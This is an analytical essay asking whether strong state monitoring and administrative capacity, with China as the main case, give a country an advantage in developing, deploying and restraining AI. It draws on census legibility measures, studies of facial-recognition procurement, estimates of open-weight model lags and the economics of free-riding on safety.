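# Does Strong State Monitoring Help a Country Govern Transformative Technology?

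## What monitoring capacity is, and what it could be an advantage in

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. Political scientists and historians use the idea to explain why some states collect taxes and vaccinate children across their whole territory, while others cannot enforce their laws outside the capital. Some writers now use it to predict that governments able to watch and administer their societies closely will build artificial intelligence (AI) faster, put it to use sooner and control its dangers better than other governments. China, with its extensive surveillance and a ruling party that directs much of the economy, is the usual example.

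The prediction conflates two parts of state capacity. Monitoring capacity is the ability to find out what people, firms, machines or other states are doing. Administrative capacity is the ability to turn decisions into action through officials, rules and enforcement. A tax office that knows what every household earns but cannot make anyone pay has monitoring capacity but little administrative capacity. Lee and Zhang (2013), in *The Art of Counting the Governed*, describe Italy as a milder case, where people constantly encounter inspectors, forms and regulations, and many bribe inspectors and hide income precisely because the state is everywhere.

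*The Lay of the Land* (Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues, 2016) defines state capacity more formally, as the strength of the causal effect of a government's policies on the outcomes it wants. That strength depends on the resources the government can deploy. If two governments adopt the same vaccination plan, the one with more capacity ends up with more vaccinated children. Researchers can't observe a causal effect directly, but they can measure resources, and Brambor and colleagues regard information as the most important and general of these. Their definition also avoids the circularity of measuring capacity by the outcomes it is supposed to explain, such as low crime or high tax receipts.

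### Reach and despotism

Strong monitoring and authoritarian rule are different, though easy to confuse. In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) drew the distinction that most later work relies on. Despotic power is the rulers' ability to act without negotiating with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its territory. Chinese and Roman emperors had almost unlimited despotic power in principle, but they had great difficulty reaching anyone out of their sight.

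Since a state can have much or little of either power, there are four types:

| | Little infrastructural power | Much infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Little despotic power** | Feudal (medieval European kingdoms) | Bureaucratic (capitalist democracies) |
| **Much despotic power** | Imperial (ancient Egypt, Rome) | Authoritarian (Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union) |

Monitoring is mostly a form of infrastructural power. Modern democracies tax income at source, which no state could do before about 1850. They also hold huge numbers of records on their citizens and can enforce a decision almost anywhere within a day. Mann therefore calls democracies "despotically weak" but "infrastructurally strong". He suggests that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably gave up some infrastructural reach in exchange for despotic power, since neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as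 fully as Britain did. He makes this point in passing in a theoretical essay and gives no figures for it, but it contradicts the assumption that harsher rule means tighter control.

Mann treats the two powers as related in practice. As a state's reach grows, it makes more binding rules and becomes more likely to act despotically towards individuals and marginal groups. Democracies remain feeble towards dominant groups by historical standards. This matters for AI because a government would have to watch some of the world's richest companies, and its easy access to a clerk's payslip is poor evidence that it could easily see a laboratory's plans.

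Lee and Zhang use Soviet Central Asia in the 1920s as an example of an autocracy that knew little about its subjects. Moscow banned bride-prices, child marriage and polygamy, and required couples to register their marriages with proof of age and consent. The rules hardly took hold outside the main towns because distances were vast, much of the population was nomadic, and families kept officials out of their affairs. Many men did not even report the birth of a child, and went to a mullah for a private wedding instead of registering their marriage. The government had ample despotic power but did not know how old most brides were.

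### Legibility and how researchers measure it

Moscow lacked what the political scientist James C. Scott, in his 1998 book *Seeing Like a State*, calls legibility, the extent to which a society is recorded in forms that central officials can read and use. His best-known example, which Lee and Zhang retell, is land. In many villages, custom governed its use. Everyone could gather firewood for the family but not for sale, and in a bad year a household might send a recently married woman without children back to her parents. Villagers needed to know who was related to whom, while a tax collector needed to know how much a plot yielded and who would pay the tax on it. So the state drew a cadaster, a map of individual plots tied to a register of owners, which created the status of title-holder.

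Researchers measure legibility mainly by the instruments that produce it. Brambor and colleagues record whether each of 85 countries had a reliable census, a permanent statistical agency and a regular statistical yearbook from the French Revolution to the Second World War. Another measure counts the years a state has kept a land register, weighted by the register's quality. Vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer use it to cross-check their own results in *No taxation without informational foundation* (2023). None of these instruments is exclusive to autocracies. The United States held its first census in 1790 to share out seats in Congress, and many early supporters of the British census distrusted the government and wanted statistics as a safeguard against corruption.

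Knowing that a country holds a census tells us little about the quality of that census, so researchers test it indirectly. People who do not know their exact age tend to guess a number ending in 0 or 5, which produces spikes in the data that demographers call age heaping. Lee and Zhang argue that less heaping indicates more frequent contact with the state, because schools, conscription, pensions and voting give people reasons to know their age, and birth certificates and identity cards help them work it out. They quote a Moroccan woman from an older study who told a census-taker, "I have nothing to estimate with."

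The commonest measure is Whipple's index. U.S. Census Bureau's *Age Heaping in the 2020 Census Demographic and Housing Characteristics File (DHC)* (2023) sets out the steps: count the people aged 23 to 62 whose reported age ends in 0 or 5, multiply by 5, divide by everyone aged 23 to 62, and multiply by 100. Take an imaginary town with 1,000 people at each of those 40 ages. Eight of the ages (25, 30 and so on up to 60) end in 0 or 5, so if everyone reports correctly the index is

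5 × 8,000 / 40,000 × 100 = 100.

Now let one in ten of the other 32,000 people round to the nearest multiple of five. That moves 3,200 people onto the round ages, and the index becomes

5 × 11,200 / 40,000 × 100 = 140.

This counts as "rough" on the Bureau's scale, where scores under 105 are highly accurate and 500 would mean that every reported age was a round one. In a town with equal numbers of people at each age, the index is 100 + 400*q*, where *q* is the share of people with non-round ages who report a round one.

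The United States scored 101.8 in 2000, 102.2 in 2010 and 105.9 in 2020. By the formula, the 2020 score corresponds to about 1.5 per cent of people rounding, although real populations are not as even as the imaginary town. Americans still knew their ages, but when a household did not respond, census-takers asked a neighbour or landlord, and they did so more often in 2020 than in 2010. Among the 14.7 million people for whom the census had an age but no date of birth, the index was 203.0; without them it was 100.9. Even in a rich democracy with good records, legibility depends partly on households responding to the census.

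Lee and Zhang use a related measure, the Myers index, which measures how much people favour any final digit when reporting their ages and runs from 0 to 90. Switzerland scored 0.154 in 2000, France 0.315 in 2006 and Sierra Leone 22.07 in 2004, which means that at least 22 per cent of Sierra Leone's people misstated their ages. Low scores go with high rates of birth registration (a correlation of −0.72 across 49 countries), and adjusting for income barely weakens the link. The countries that did far better than their income would predict were China in 1982 and Rwanda in 1991. Both were autocracies, so legibility is possible under authoritarian rule, though not guaranteed. Rwanda's genocide came three years after that census, so a good score does not indicate how a government will use its reach.

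The measure has other weaknesses. Economic historians usually read heaping as a sign of poor numeracy, while political scientists read it as a sign of a weak state. A'Hearn, Delfino and Nuvolari try to resolve this disagreement in *Cognition, Culture, and State Capacity*, using census data from nineteenth-century Italy. People may also misstate an age they know, because a government that attaches consequences to a fact gives them a reason to misreport it. *Use of the average age ratio method in analyzing age heaping* reports little heaping overall in China's censuses, and links what it does find to policies on late marriage and retirement.

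### Does information make a state more capable?

Taxation is the best-studied case. Vom Hau and his co-authors used census accuracy to measure legibility and compared between 40 and 60 countries in most of their tests, over the decades from 1980 to 2010. After adjusting for income, political regime, population density and terrain, they found that an increase of one standard deviation in legibility was associated with an increase in tax revenue of 3.1 percentage points of GDP, 1.0 from direct taxes and 2.1 from indirect ones. Revenue from natural resources showed no link, as one would expect, since a government can tax an oil well without knowing its citizens. Personal income tax showed no link either, which is more surprising because it seems to require the most knowledge about individuals. Vom Hau and his colleagues suggest that the tax is too small in much of the developing world for a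 link to appear.

Correlations of this sort cannot show which came first, so the study also traces the sequence in Chile and Argentina. In the 1830s a Chilean census reached about half of the country's administrative units, and a survey of rural property listed some 12,000 holdings. The government opened a statistics office in the 1840s with a handful of staff, borrowed parish records from the Catholic Church and made counting an extra duty for provincial governors. Internal taxes grew almost fortyfold between 1840 and 1875, and by 1879 Chile taxed property, inheritance and income. The study's proposed explanation is that records collected for one purpose, and the people who have learned to collect them, can also serve other purposes. Wealthy Chileans helped because they wanted the figures for their own investments.

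France is harder for the theory to explain. Its revolutionaries created a land tax in 1791 that was supposed to take the same share from everyone, but some taxpayers paid 2.4 per cent and others 50. To correct this, Napoleon began mapping and valuing every plot in the country in 1807. Surveyors covered one or two cantons (small groups of communes) in each department every year, and state-appointed experts set the values. After Napoleon's fall, the landowners pushed back. A law of 1821 made the survey optional, left the valuation to local proprietors and ended the effort to even out the burden between communes. The work was complete by about 1846.

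Because the survey spread slowly, places that had it can be compared with places that did not. Degrave (2024), in *The Limits of Informational Capacity*, dated the survey in 2,697 cantons. As the mapped share of a department grew, its land tax did not rise and, if anything, fell. Tax collectors became no more professional, and the state went on billeting soldiers on late payers. A benefit appeared only much later. In 1881, communes where central experts had done the survey collected about 3.5 per cent more direct tax per head than nearby communes where landowners had controlled it. The centrally surveyed communes also tended to be closer to administrative towns and on easier ground; Degrave adjusts for this but cannot exclude other hidden differences. The published version, *The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026), again finds no gain in aggregate revenue, a fall in the short run, and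 positive local effects of the centralised survey in the long run.

The missing revenue should not count for too much, because officials said at the time that they wanted fairness more than money. But they did not achieve fairness between communes either, because the government lost the will to act on the maps it had, and after 1821 it let the people with most to lose record the values. Degrave's study can separate the effect of information from that of other reforms better than a cross-country comparison can, so it deserves more weight on the narrow question of whether information by itself makes a state stronger. The Chilean evidence suggests that information can help where powerful people want the state to have it.

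### The monitoring chain

The problems in France arose after the measuring was done. For monitoring to change anything, someone has to detect a fact and report it truthfully, a person with authority has to decide what to do, and officials have to enforce the decision. These four steps make up the monitoring chain. Broadstreet's *State capacity*, an essay by the political scientist Pavithra Suryanarayan, similarly describes local officials as people who gather information, detect non-compliance and enforce decisions. *Population Census, State Legibility, and Politics of Data in China* (2024) separates two of these steps in China's census, distinguishing what the state's data collection picks up from what the bureaucracy then distorts on the way to the top.

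Because each step depends on the one before it, the weakest step limits the result most. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a state detects 95 per cent of dangerous projects, that half of the reports arrive intact, and that decision and enforcement each succeed 80 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent, the state stops 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 30 per cent, of the projects. Perfect detection would raise that to 32 per cent, while getting three quarters of the reports through intact would raise it to 46 per cent. The number of cameras a state has is therefore a poor measure of its control. More detection can also produce more false positives, alarms about someone or something harmless, which take up attention at later steps.

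### What there is to watch, and what it might help with

With AI, a state may want to watch four quite different things.

- **Persons:** who is using an AI system to plan an attack, for example, or who has the skills to build one.
- **Firms:** what a developer is training, what its tests found and how well it guards the result.
- **Chips and models:** where the hardware is, what is running on it and who holds copies of the software.
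- **Foreign states:** what a rival is building, and whether it is keeping its promises. Verification is the means by which one state checks that another is keeping an agreement.

Age heaping, land registers and most of the literature on legibility concern people and their property. A government could know every citizen's date of birth without knowing what a data centre is computing.

Chips and models need a category of their own because making an AI model is easier to detect than using one. Compute is the processing power used to train or run models, and specialised chips supply most of it. Training, the process of making a model, takes very many chips for a frontier model, one among the most capable in existence at a given time. Inference, which is running the model afterwards, takes far fewer. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour,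 anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. Nathan Gardels, in *China’s Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, calls it a paradox that a closed society like China spreads open models around the world while the United States produces mostly closed ones. The paradox is sharper for monitoring, because a state that monitored a model's training can no longer see how the model is used once it is published.

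A state might have an advantage in developing AI, in deploying it in factories, hospitals and police stations, or in restraining it, which here means preventing dangerous training, dangerous use or careless release. Success at one can make another harder. For example, a government that gives its AI companies large amounts of money and data has a reason not to slow them down.

Restraint poses a special problem because safety from a catastrophe is a collective good, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped to provide it. A company that delays a risky model bears the cost of the delay, while its competitors can free-ride, enjoying the added safety without contributing to it. If enough companies free-ride, nobody is careful. Monitoring might prevent this by exposing free-riders, provided someone can then make them contribute.

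### The claim to be tested

Put together, the case for the closely monitoring state rests on six premises:

1. Surveillance and central direction speed the development and use of AI.
2. AI safety is a collective good, and providing it requires monitoring.
3. A state with strong monitoring capacity can see the things that matter for AI safety.
4. What it sees reaches the people who decide, without serious distortion.
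5. Those people act on it for the common good, rather than to protect their own position.
6. Rivalry with other states does not prevent them from doing so.

The premise about speed can be true even if all the others are false, in which case close monitoring would give a country more AI but no more safety. The other five premises depend on one another. A state that sees everything still controls little if officials lie to its leaders, and leaders who are told the truth may still use that information against their critics.

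The philosopher Nick Bostrom supports the core of the safety argument. He argues that some technologies could be so destructive that only very extensive monitoring would protect civilisation from them. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson would dispute the inference that a strong state serves the common good, because they argue that state power and liberty grow together only in a "narrow corridor", where society is strong enough to keep the state in check.

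## Whether surveillance and central direction speed the development and use of AI

Writers who expect closely monitored countries to do well at AI usually give two reasons. The first is that surveillance produces data and makes the police a customer for AI companies. The second is that central direction lets a government move money, land and electricity to an industry it has chosen. The legal scholar Angela Zhang relies on both in *Authoritarian countries’ AI advantage*, a 2024 article in The Strategist about China and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

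Zhang argues that the governments of China and the UAE create demand for AI by buying facial recognition to watch their populations, whereas the European Union has banned it from public spaces with a few narrow exceptions. Companies that work for the state also get data that Western companies would struggle to obtain. In the UAE, for example, they have trained models on anonymised hospital records. Both countries have privacy and copyright laws, but Zhang argues that officials enforce them laxly because AI development takes priority. The state can also invest through companies and funds it owns, and in China it is a supplier, customer and investor as well as a policymaker.

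Zhang cites work by the economist David Yang and various co-authors on the value of government data. Their work is the most careful evidence for any part of the argument, but it covers only one technology, facial recognition in China.

### What police data does for a company

A facial-recognition system learns from a great many images, ideally of the same faces from different angles. Chinese police have street cameras that record such images, and an AI company hired by a police department gets to work with the footage. One 2018 contract, with a city police department in Heilongjiang province, called for a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, argue that the company can then reuse the footage, or the algorithm it trained on it, in products for private customers, such as a system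 a shop might buy to follow shoppers from aisle to aisle.

Their model has one production function for each kind of software. In simplified form:

commercial software = *F*(government data, private data, shared tools, commercial staff)

government software = *G*(government data, private data, shared tools, government staff)

A firm can use government data in both government and commercial products, because using it for one does not use it up. The same goes for shared tools, such as software for managing huge datasets. But an engineer who is building a police database cannot build products for shops at the same time. A government contract that comes with more data could therefore raise or lower the firm's commercial output, depending on whether the gain from reusable data and tools exceeds the loss of engineers' time.

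The economists matched nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 7,837 facial-recognition companies. They counted those companies' products in the official register where Chinese firms must record new software, and used a machine-learning classifier to sort the products by intended customer. The classifier agreed with human labels only 72 per cent of the time, but they counted a product as commercial only if its description clearly pointed to a commercial use.

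Beraja and colleagues compared police contracts with each other, because comparing companies that had contracts with companies that had none would have revealed little about the effect of data. Good companies win contracts, and a contract brings money and prestige as well as data. They called a contract data-rich if it came from a prefecture (the level of government below a province) with more high-resolution cameras per person than the median, and data-scarce if it came from one with fewer. Using a method called triple differences, they measured how much a company's output changed after its first contract, adjusted for what other companies were doing at the same time, and tested whether the change was larger for data-rich contracts than for data-scarce ones.

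Three years after a first contract, companies with data-scarce contracts had released about 5.8 more commercial products than their starting level and the industry trend would predict, and companies with data-rich contracts had released about 7.7 more. The difference of 1.9 products (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 0.8 to 2.9) is the estimated effect of richer data, and equals 20.2 per cent of what the companies had produced before their contracts. Companies with data-rich contracts also released 2.9 more government products, so their commercial growth did not come at the expense of police work.

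Most of the growth, then, occurred even when the contract was with a police force that had few cameras. Some of it may still be due to data, because even a poorly equipped force has footage. But money, reputation and a first large customer could explain it just as well, and any government that buys software can provide those.

The estimate of 1.9 holds only if the two groups of companies would otherwise have grown alike. Winners of data-rich contracts were older on average, had more capital ($35.3 million against $19.9 million) and had already released more software (27.4 products against 21.2). However, their commercial output was not growing significantly faster before the contract, and the estimate barely changed when the economists adjusted for these traits, the value of the contract and local income. It also held when they dropped contracts from Beijing and Shanghai, and when they looked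 only at subsidiaries whose parent group had already worked for the government, for whom another contract should add little prestige. Checks of this kind cannot rule out the possibility that police forces with many cameras are good at spotting companies that are about to grow quickly.

Beraja and colleagues note some limits to their findings. China supports its AI companies with subsidies as well as data. A government that gives data to a few companies may also discourage others from entering the market, in which case the industry gains less than the chosen firms do. The mechanism does not require an autocracy either. They cite Amazon's contract with Britain's National Health Service for AI medical services, which Amazon needs the service's records to develop. They leave open whether surveillance states have an advantage in AI overall.

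### When the police buy because of unrest

The same group, joined by Andrew Kao, then asked in *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) whether contracts that serve political control also help companies. They added data on 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news media reported in China between 2014 and 2020.

Prefectures with more unrest in one quarter bought more facial recognition in the next. A rise of one standard deviation in unrest was associated with a rise of about 0.2 standard deviations in purchases. Something else, such as a change in the local economy, could have caused both, so the economists used the weather as an instrument, meaning a factor that affects unrest but should not otherwise affect what the police buy. They used an algorithm to select the combinations of 18 weather measures, including rain, thunder and visibility, that best predicted unrest, taking into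 account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day.

Unrest predicted in this way raised purchases by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. But the algorithm splits the data at random, and the median estimate over 100 random starts was 0.24, so the true effect is probably closer to that. Weather alone did not strongly predict unrest, so the instrument also needs data on unrest in other prefectures. It is less clear for unrest elsewhere than for weather that any effect on purchases comes only through local unrest.

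Testing whether the purchases work is harder, because the places with the most unrest buy the most. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at days when the weather favoured unrest, and found that the weather had less effect where the police had already built up a stock of AI. A stock one standard deviation larger cut the effect by about a quarter, and a larger joint stock of AI and cameras cut it by more than half. AI bought by schools, hospitals and banks made no clear difference, which suggests that the police systems mattered, rather than a general taste for technology. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest. In terms of the monitoring chain, cameras can detect an event, but it goes unreported if nobody can analyse the footage.

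The economists inferred that a police contract was politically motivated if the prefecture had seen above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Within two years of its first such contract, a company had released about 10 more software products than otherwise expected, an increase of 48.6 per cent. About half of the additional products were commercial.

A company might also gain from working in a restive place for reasons unrelated to policing, such as closer ties with nervous officials. So Beraja and colleagues compared police contracts with contracts from other public bodies in the same restive prefectures. The police contracts led to 9.8 more products. Adjusting for company size and contract value reduced this to 4.0, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, although a version using predicted unrest gave a similar figure that was statistically significant. They reply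 that a contract helps a company partly through its value, so adjusting for value removes part of the effect they want to measure. That defence is fair if the question is whether repression pays for innovation, but if the question is whether surveillance data makes companies better, the money is a rival explanation that these results do little to rule out.

Exports give some indication of quality. Companies with politically motivated police contracts were 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies with other public contracts in similar places. That effect is large, since only about 1 per cent of the companies with such police contracts exported at all. But the data cover just 176 deals, and the economists took many of them from a list of surveillance technology that governments had bought, so the result mainly concerns how well Chinese companies compete in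 selling surveillance. They evidently compete well, since they held the top four places for facial recognition in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology accuracy rankings that the study reports.

The economists describe the new products as mostly small inventions made with an advanced technology, and do not claim that the companies pushed the frontier forward. They do not think China's AI innovation stems mainly from repression, or its political stability mainly from AI, but they worry that AI innovation and repression help each other and so entrench the country's rulers. Because they studied only facial recognition, they cannot tell whether its growth drew people and money away from other kinds of AI. This is an important limit here, because the most capable AI systems of 2026 are built around language.

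### From faces to language

Language models learn mainly from text, much of it on the public web, and street cameras produce none. The model in the 2022 study suggests that surveillance data should therefore do little to help develop them. Beraja and colleagues point out that government data may add nothing if private data is a good enough substitute. Street video has hardly any substitute, since no company films whole cities, but developers anywhere can collect web text, books and computer code without a police contract.

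A state may hold useful text, such as court files, medical notes and tax correspondence. Li Keqiang, then China's premier, said in 2019 that government agencies controlled 80 per cent of the country's data. Such records could help a company build a specialised medical or legal product, but nobody has shown that they improve a general language model. A study like the one on cameras would be hard to do for language models, because only a few companies train frontier models and each draws on many sources.

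Facial recognition and frontier language models also differ in how much compute they need. A facial-recognition company could start with modest capital and grow on police contracts, but training a frontier language model takes very many advanced chips, and China buys its best chips from abroad.

By late 2026 the leading public models came from American companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with China close behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had reached earlier. On 3 December the best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. China therefore leads in open-weight models, partly because American companies keep their strongest models closed.

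Other estimates differ somewhat. A Mozilla report puts the lag at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis in October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, three points below Claude Opus 5.5 and two points above three other leading American models, as Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Such estimates depend heavily on the choice of tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring models from different years on one fixed set of tests, because people design each benchmark for the models of its time. Still, all these estimates place China close behind the leader.

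A lag of about three months does not show that surveillance is useless for language models. China might have been further behind without it. Other factors, usually said to be chips and censorship, might also have kept China from leading, with or without surveillance.

The case for central direction is fairly good in chips. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Beijing has responded with tax breaks, procurement mandates and informal pressure on state-linked data centres to buy from Huawei and other domestic makers (Yu, *China's Approach to AI*, 2026). Imported chips still dominate the top end, however. In July 2026 Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model because demand exceeded its computing capacity (Krywko, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, 2026). Moonshot was short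 of compute for inference, but a company short of chips for its customers also has fewer to spare for training. Krywko suggests that publishing the model's weights made sense for Moonshot partly because other organisations could then run it on their own machines.

None of this measures how large the lag would be without the controls. The UAE is a rough comparison because Zhang describes it as an authoritarian state with free access to advanced chips. Falcon, a language model from a state-funded institute there, rivalled models from Meta and Alphabet on several measures in 2023, but none of the leading models of late 2026 comes from the UAE. The comparison is weak evidence because a small country has few researchers, but it suggests that authoritarian rule and plentiful chips are not enough to produce a leading model.

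Censorship probably explains less of the lag. Bequelin (2026), in *Shooting the Suns*, notes that the Chinese authorities have strictly controlled the media, academia and online content throughout the country's economic opening. These controls reduce the amount of candid Chinese text available for training models, and developers must also work to keep a model's answers within the state's rules for AI providers. But developers can also collect foreign text, and political restrictions should harm answers about history or politics more than those about mathematics and programming, which weigh heavily in most comparisons of models. If censorship slows Chinese AI, it may do so in ways that benchmarks barely measure, for instance by making researchers cautious about what they publish or discuss.

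### What central direction contributes

The Chinese state has helped language models more by building power stations than by surveillance. Yu writes that planners treat servers and power plants as one category of infrastructure. Since 2022 a national project has moved computing work from the crowded eastern provinces to the west, where land and electricity are cheap, and planners have scheduled wind farms, solar farms and nuclear plants together with clusters of data centres. According to Yu, China has twice the energy capacity of the United States. Half of the world's top AI researchers in 2025 were born in China, though not all of them work there.

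China has plenty of the AI inputs that its government can order or subsidise, but is short of the one that foreign governments control.

"Central direction" is also a misleading name for much of this. In an official slogan, the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. Provinces and cities compete to attract talent and invest in favoured industries, and private companies compete as well. Bequelin describes an early precedent. In 1984 Wan Runnan, an engineer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and some colleagues founded the country's first private computer company. It soon overtook state-led efforts to write software for typing Chinese characters. Its first customers were ministries and state-owned firms, so the state helped more by buying from the company than by trying to develop the software itself.

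Central direction can also do serious harm. Bequelin recalls that Mao's government persecuted scientists and, in the decade after 1966, closed schools and universities across China. A government with the administrative reach to build a power grid for data centres can also use it to shut universities, so the effect of that reach on AI depends on what the leadership wants at the time.

Building power lines and training engineers mostly takes administrative capacity. A government needs to do some monitoring to learn where electricity is scarce, but it does not need to watch its citizens. Democracies have run similar projects. Beraja and colleagues mention the American defence research agency DARPA, whose work helped create the internet, and the French state's nuclear programme. This part of China's advantage is real, but it is poor evidence for the value of surveillance.

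### What surveillance may cost

The studies of facial recognition follow companies for two or three years. Any damage surveillance does to an economy may take longer to appear and may fall on people who do not sell to the police.

East Germany is the best-studied example. Its secret police, the Stasi, had many more informers per head in some places than in others, partly because of how it organised its regions. Neighbouring places on opposite sides of an administrative border could therefore be alike in most respects but differ in how many informers they had. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compared such places after reunification. Where there had been more informers, people trusted each other and public institutions less, and the effect persisted. Incomes and self-employment were also lower, and unemployment was higher.

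An earlier version of the study, *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (2015), also found fewer patents per head where spying had been denser, using a second method that allowed for fixed differences between counties. IZA's summary of that version, *The Long Shadow of Stasi Spying*, gives the plausible reason that it is very difficult to run a business without trusting clients and trading partners. The economists revised the paper substantially before publication, and the abstract of the published article does not mention patents, so the finding on trust deserves more confidence than the one on patents.

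Stasi informers also differed from cameras because they might be colleagues or friends, and learning this gave people a reason to distrust whoever they met. Cameras may make people resent the state without making them wary of their business partners. On the other hand, an algorithm that picks out faces at a protest could make people careful about whom they are seen with. The German results do not establish which is closer to the truth in China, but they do show that a gain in one industry is not the same as a gain for the economy. Police contracts could help a facial-recognition company while the same policing makes it harder for others to start a business.

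### Putting AI to use

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that spreading a technology through the economy matters more than inventing it. Ding studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, which raise productivity only after many industries have reorganised around them. This takes decades, and the country that made the breakthrough does not always gain most. Germany led the United States in much of the science behind late nineteenth-century industry, especially chemistry. But American colleges trained many ordinary mechanical engineers, American factories adopted standardised machine production more widely, and the United States pulled ahead in productivity.

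Ding expects the outcome for AI to depend on how many people can adapt existing models for use in places such as hospitals and warehouses, and on how well universities and companies work together. Surveillance has no part in this account. Ding has also argued that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it, so observers who count papers and patents overrate the country. Yu's figures on Chinese patents and top researchers are indicators of this kind. Yu also describes China's policy of teaching AI in primary and secondary schools, which is closer to what Ding thinks matters, though those pupils will not enter the workforce for years.

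China's government is trying to fix the problem through central planning. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, published a plan for "AI Plus", a programme to bring AI into research, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The government wants new smart devices and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) to reach more than 70 per cent penetration in these fields by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, and it expects an "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. The central government sets the direction, and provinces and cities draw up local plans and find projects and companies to support. Yu describes the same arrangement for AI generally, with local governments competing to invest.

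Such a programme can work quickly. A city that runs its own hospitals, schools and buses can order them to adopt a system and give a local company its first large contract. But the targets are hard to interpret. A phone with a built-in assistant might count as a smart device even if its owner never uses the assistant, and a hospital might install a system that its doctors ignore. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) distinguishes official announcements, which establish a mandate, from evaluations, which can establish what happened. English-language evidence on how China finances and carries out its AI plans is uneven, as Tran also notes, so for now there are many more announcements than evaluations.

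Adoption figures from the summer of 2025 give a baseline from about the time AI Plus began. China's official internet information centre counted 515 million users of generative AI that June, or 36.5 per cent of the population. In a survey that August by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, 54.6 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used it. The United States looks far ahead, but the Chinese percentage includes children and pensioners in the population. China had about 858 million people aged 16 to 59. If every user had belonged to that group, the rate would have been

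515 / 858 = 60 per cent.

The comparable Chinese figure is below 60 per cent, because some users were certainly younger or older, and it could be higher or lower than the American one. The two surveys also used different questions and samples, so they cannot show which country was ahead even then.

They also don't measure what matters for Ding's argument. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as a user, but productivity rises when a factory changes how it works. The US Census Bureau comes closer by asking businesses whether they use AI, but a business with one AI subscription can give the same answer as one that has rebuilt its production line. China's AI Plus target counts devices and agents, and that count could rise through sales of new phones alone. Comparing the two countries properly would require asking firms of similar size in similar industries the same questions about particular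 tasks.

People in closely watched countries might take up AI faster if, as Zhang suggests, familiarity with surveillance tools has increased their trust in the companies behind them. People in China and Saudi Arabia were the most optimistic about AI in a 2022 survey by the polling company Ipsos, but this doesn't establish that surveillance increased trust, since fast economic growth could also make people hopeful about technology. Bequelin points to the tangible improvements in housing, health care and transport that most Chinese citizens have seen in their lifetimes.

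Policing is the one field where surveillance has clearly sped up the use of AI. Beraja and colleagues found that a year after a police department bought facial recognition, it was hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new ones worked at desks instead of on patrol. Ding regards this kind of reorganisation as the real test of diffusion. But here the state was the customer, owned the data and could change its own staffing, and few other employers are in that position.

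The evidence supports a narrow advantage for surveillance in developing AI, limited to products that learn from data only the police can collect. It supports a broader advantage for administrative capacity, which can supply power and data centres without surveillance. The advantage from surveillance could widen if future models learn more from video or medical records than from text. On deployment, China has shown that it can change its police forces and set ambitious targets for everyone else. We don't yet know whether the rest of its economy will adopt AI faster than America's, and the 2027 target will help answer that only if someone outside the programme can check the count.

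## Why a collective good may need monitoring

Power stations and police contracts may help a country build AI, but they don't give anyone a reason to build it carefully. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that countries and research institutions, as well as companies, may free-ride on others' spending on safety. Economists call a collective good a "public good". Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* quotes a statement in which scientists who met in Venice in 2024 used the same term to argue for global governance of AI's risks.

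A made-up example shows how free-riding arises even when everyone wants safety. Ten companies are training similar models, and each could run a safety test that costs it 12. Each test lowers the risk of a disaster, which is worth 2 to every one of the ten companies, or 20 altogether. If all ten run the test, each ends up with

10 × 2 − 12 = 8.

A company that skips its own test while the other nine run theirs gets 9 × 2 = 18 instead of 8, so it gains 10 by cheating. Since every company faces the same choice, none of them tests, and each ends up with 0. The public loses too, because the tests would have made it safer.

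The economist Mancur Olson noticed that an actor with a large enough stake is an exception and will pay for a collective good alone. If the lower risk were worth 15 to one giant company, it would spend the 12 whatever the others did. Blomquist and colleagues apply this reasoning to states, since a great power might have enough at stake to enforce safety standards at home. But they warn that great powers acting separately may push each other into a race.

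Another possible solution is a tax. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, suggests an "AI danger tax", similar to a carbon tax, that would charge companies for the harm they impose on others. This would still require monitoring, because someone has to measure the danger before charging for it. Harm that hasn't happened yet is much harder to measure than the carbon from a power station.

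### When a company will comply

Economists' usual account of rule-breaking comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*. Becker assumes that people break a rule when they expect to gain more by it than by anything else they could do with their time and resources. Offenders need not have unusual motives, since they may simply face different costs and benefits. In its simplest form, the theory implies that a company complies when

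*p* × *F* > *g*,

where *p* is the chance that cheating leads to a penalty, *F* is the size of the penalty and *g* is the gain from cheating. If the gain is 10, as in the example, and the penalty is 50, the chance of a penalty must exceed 10/50, or 0.2.

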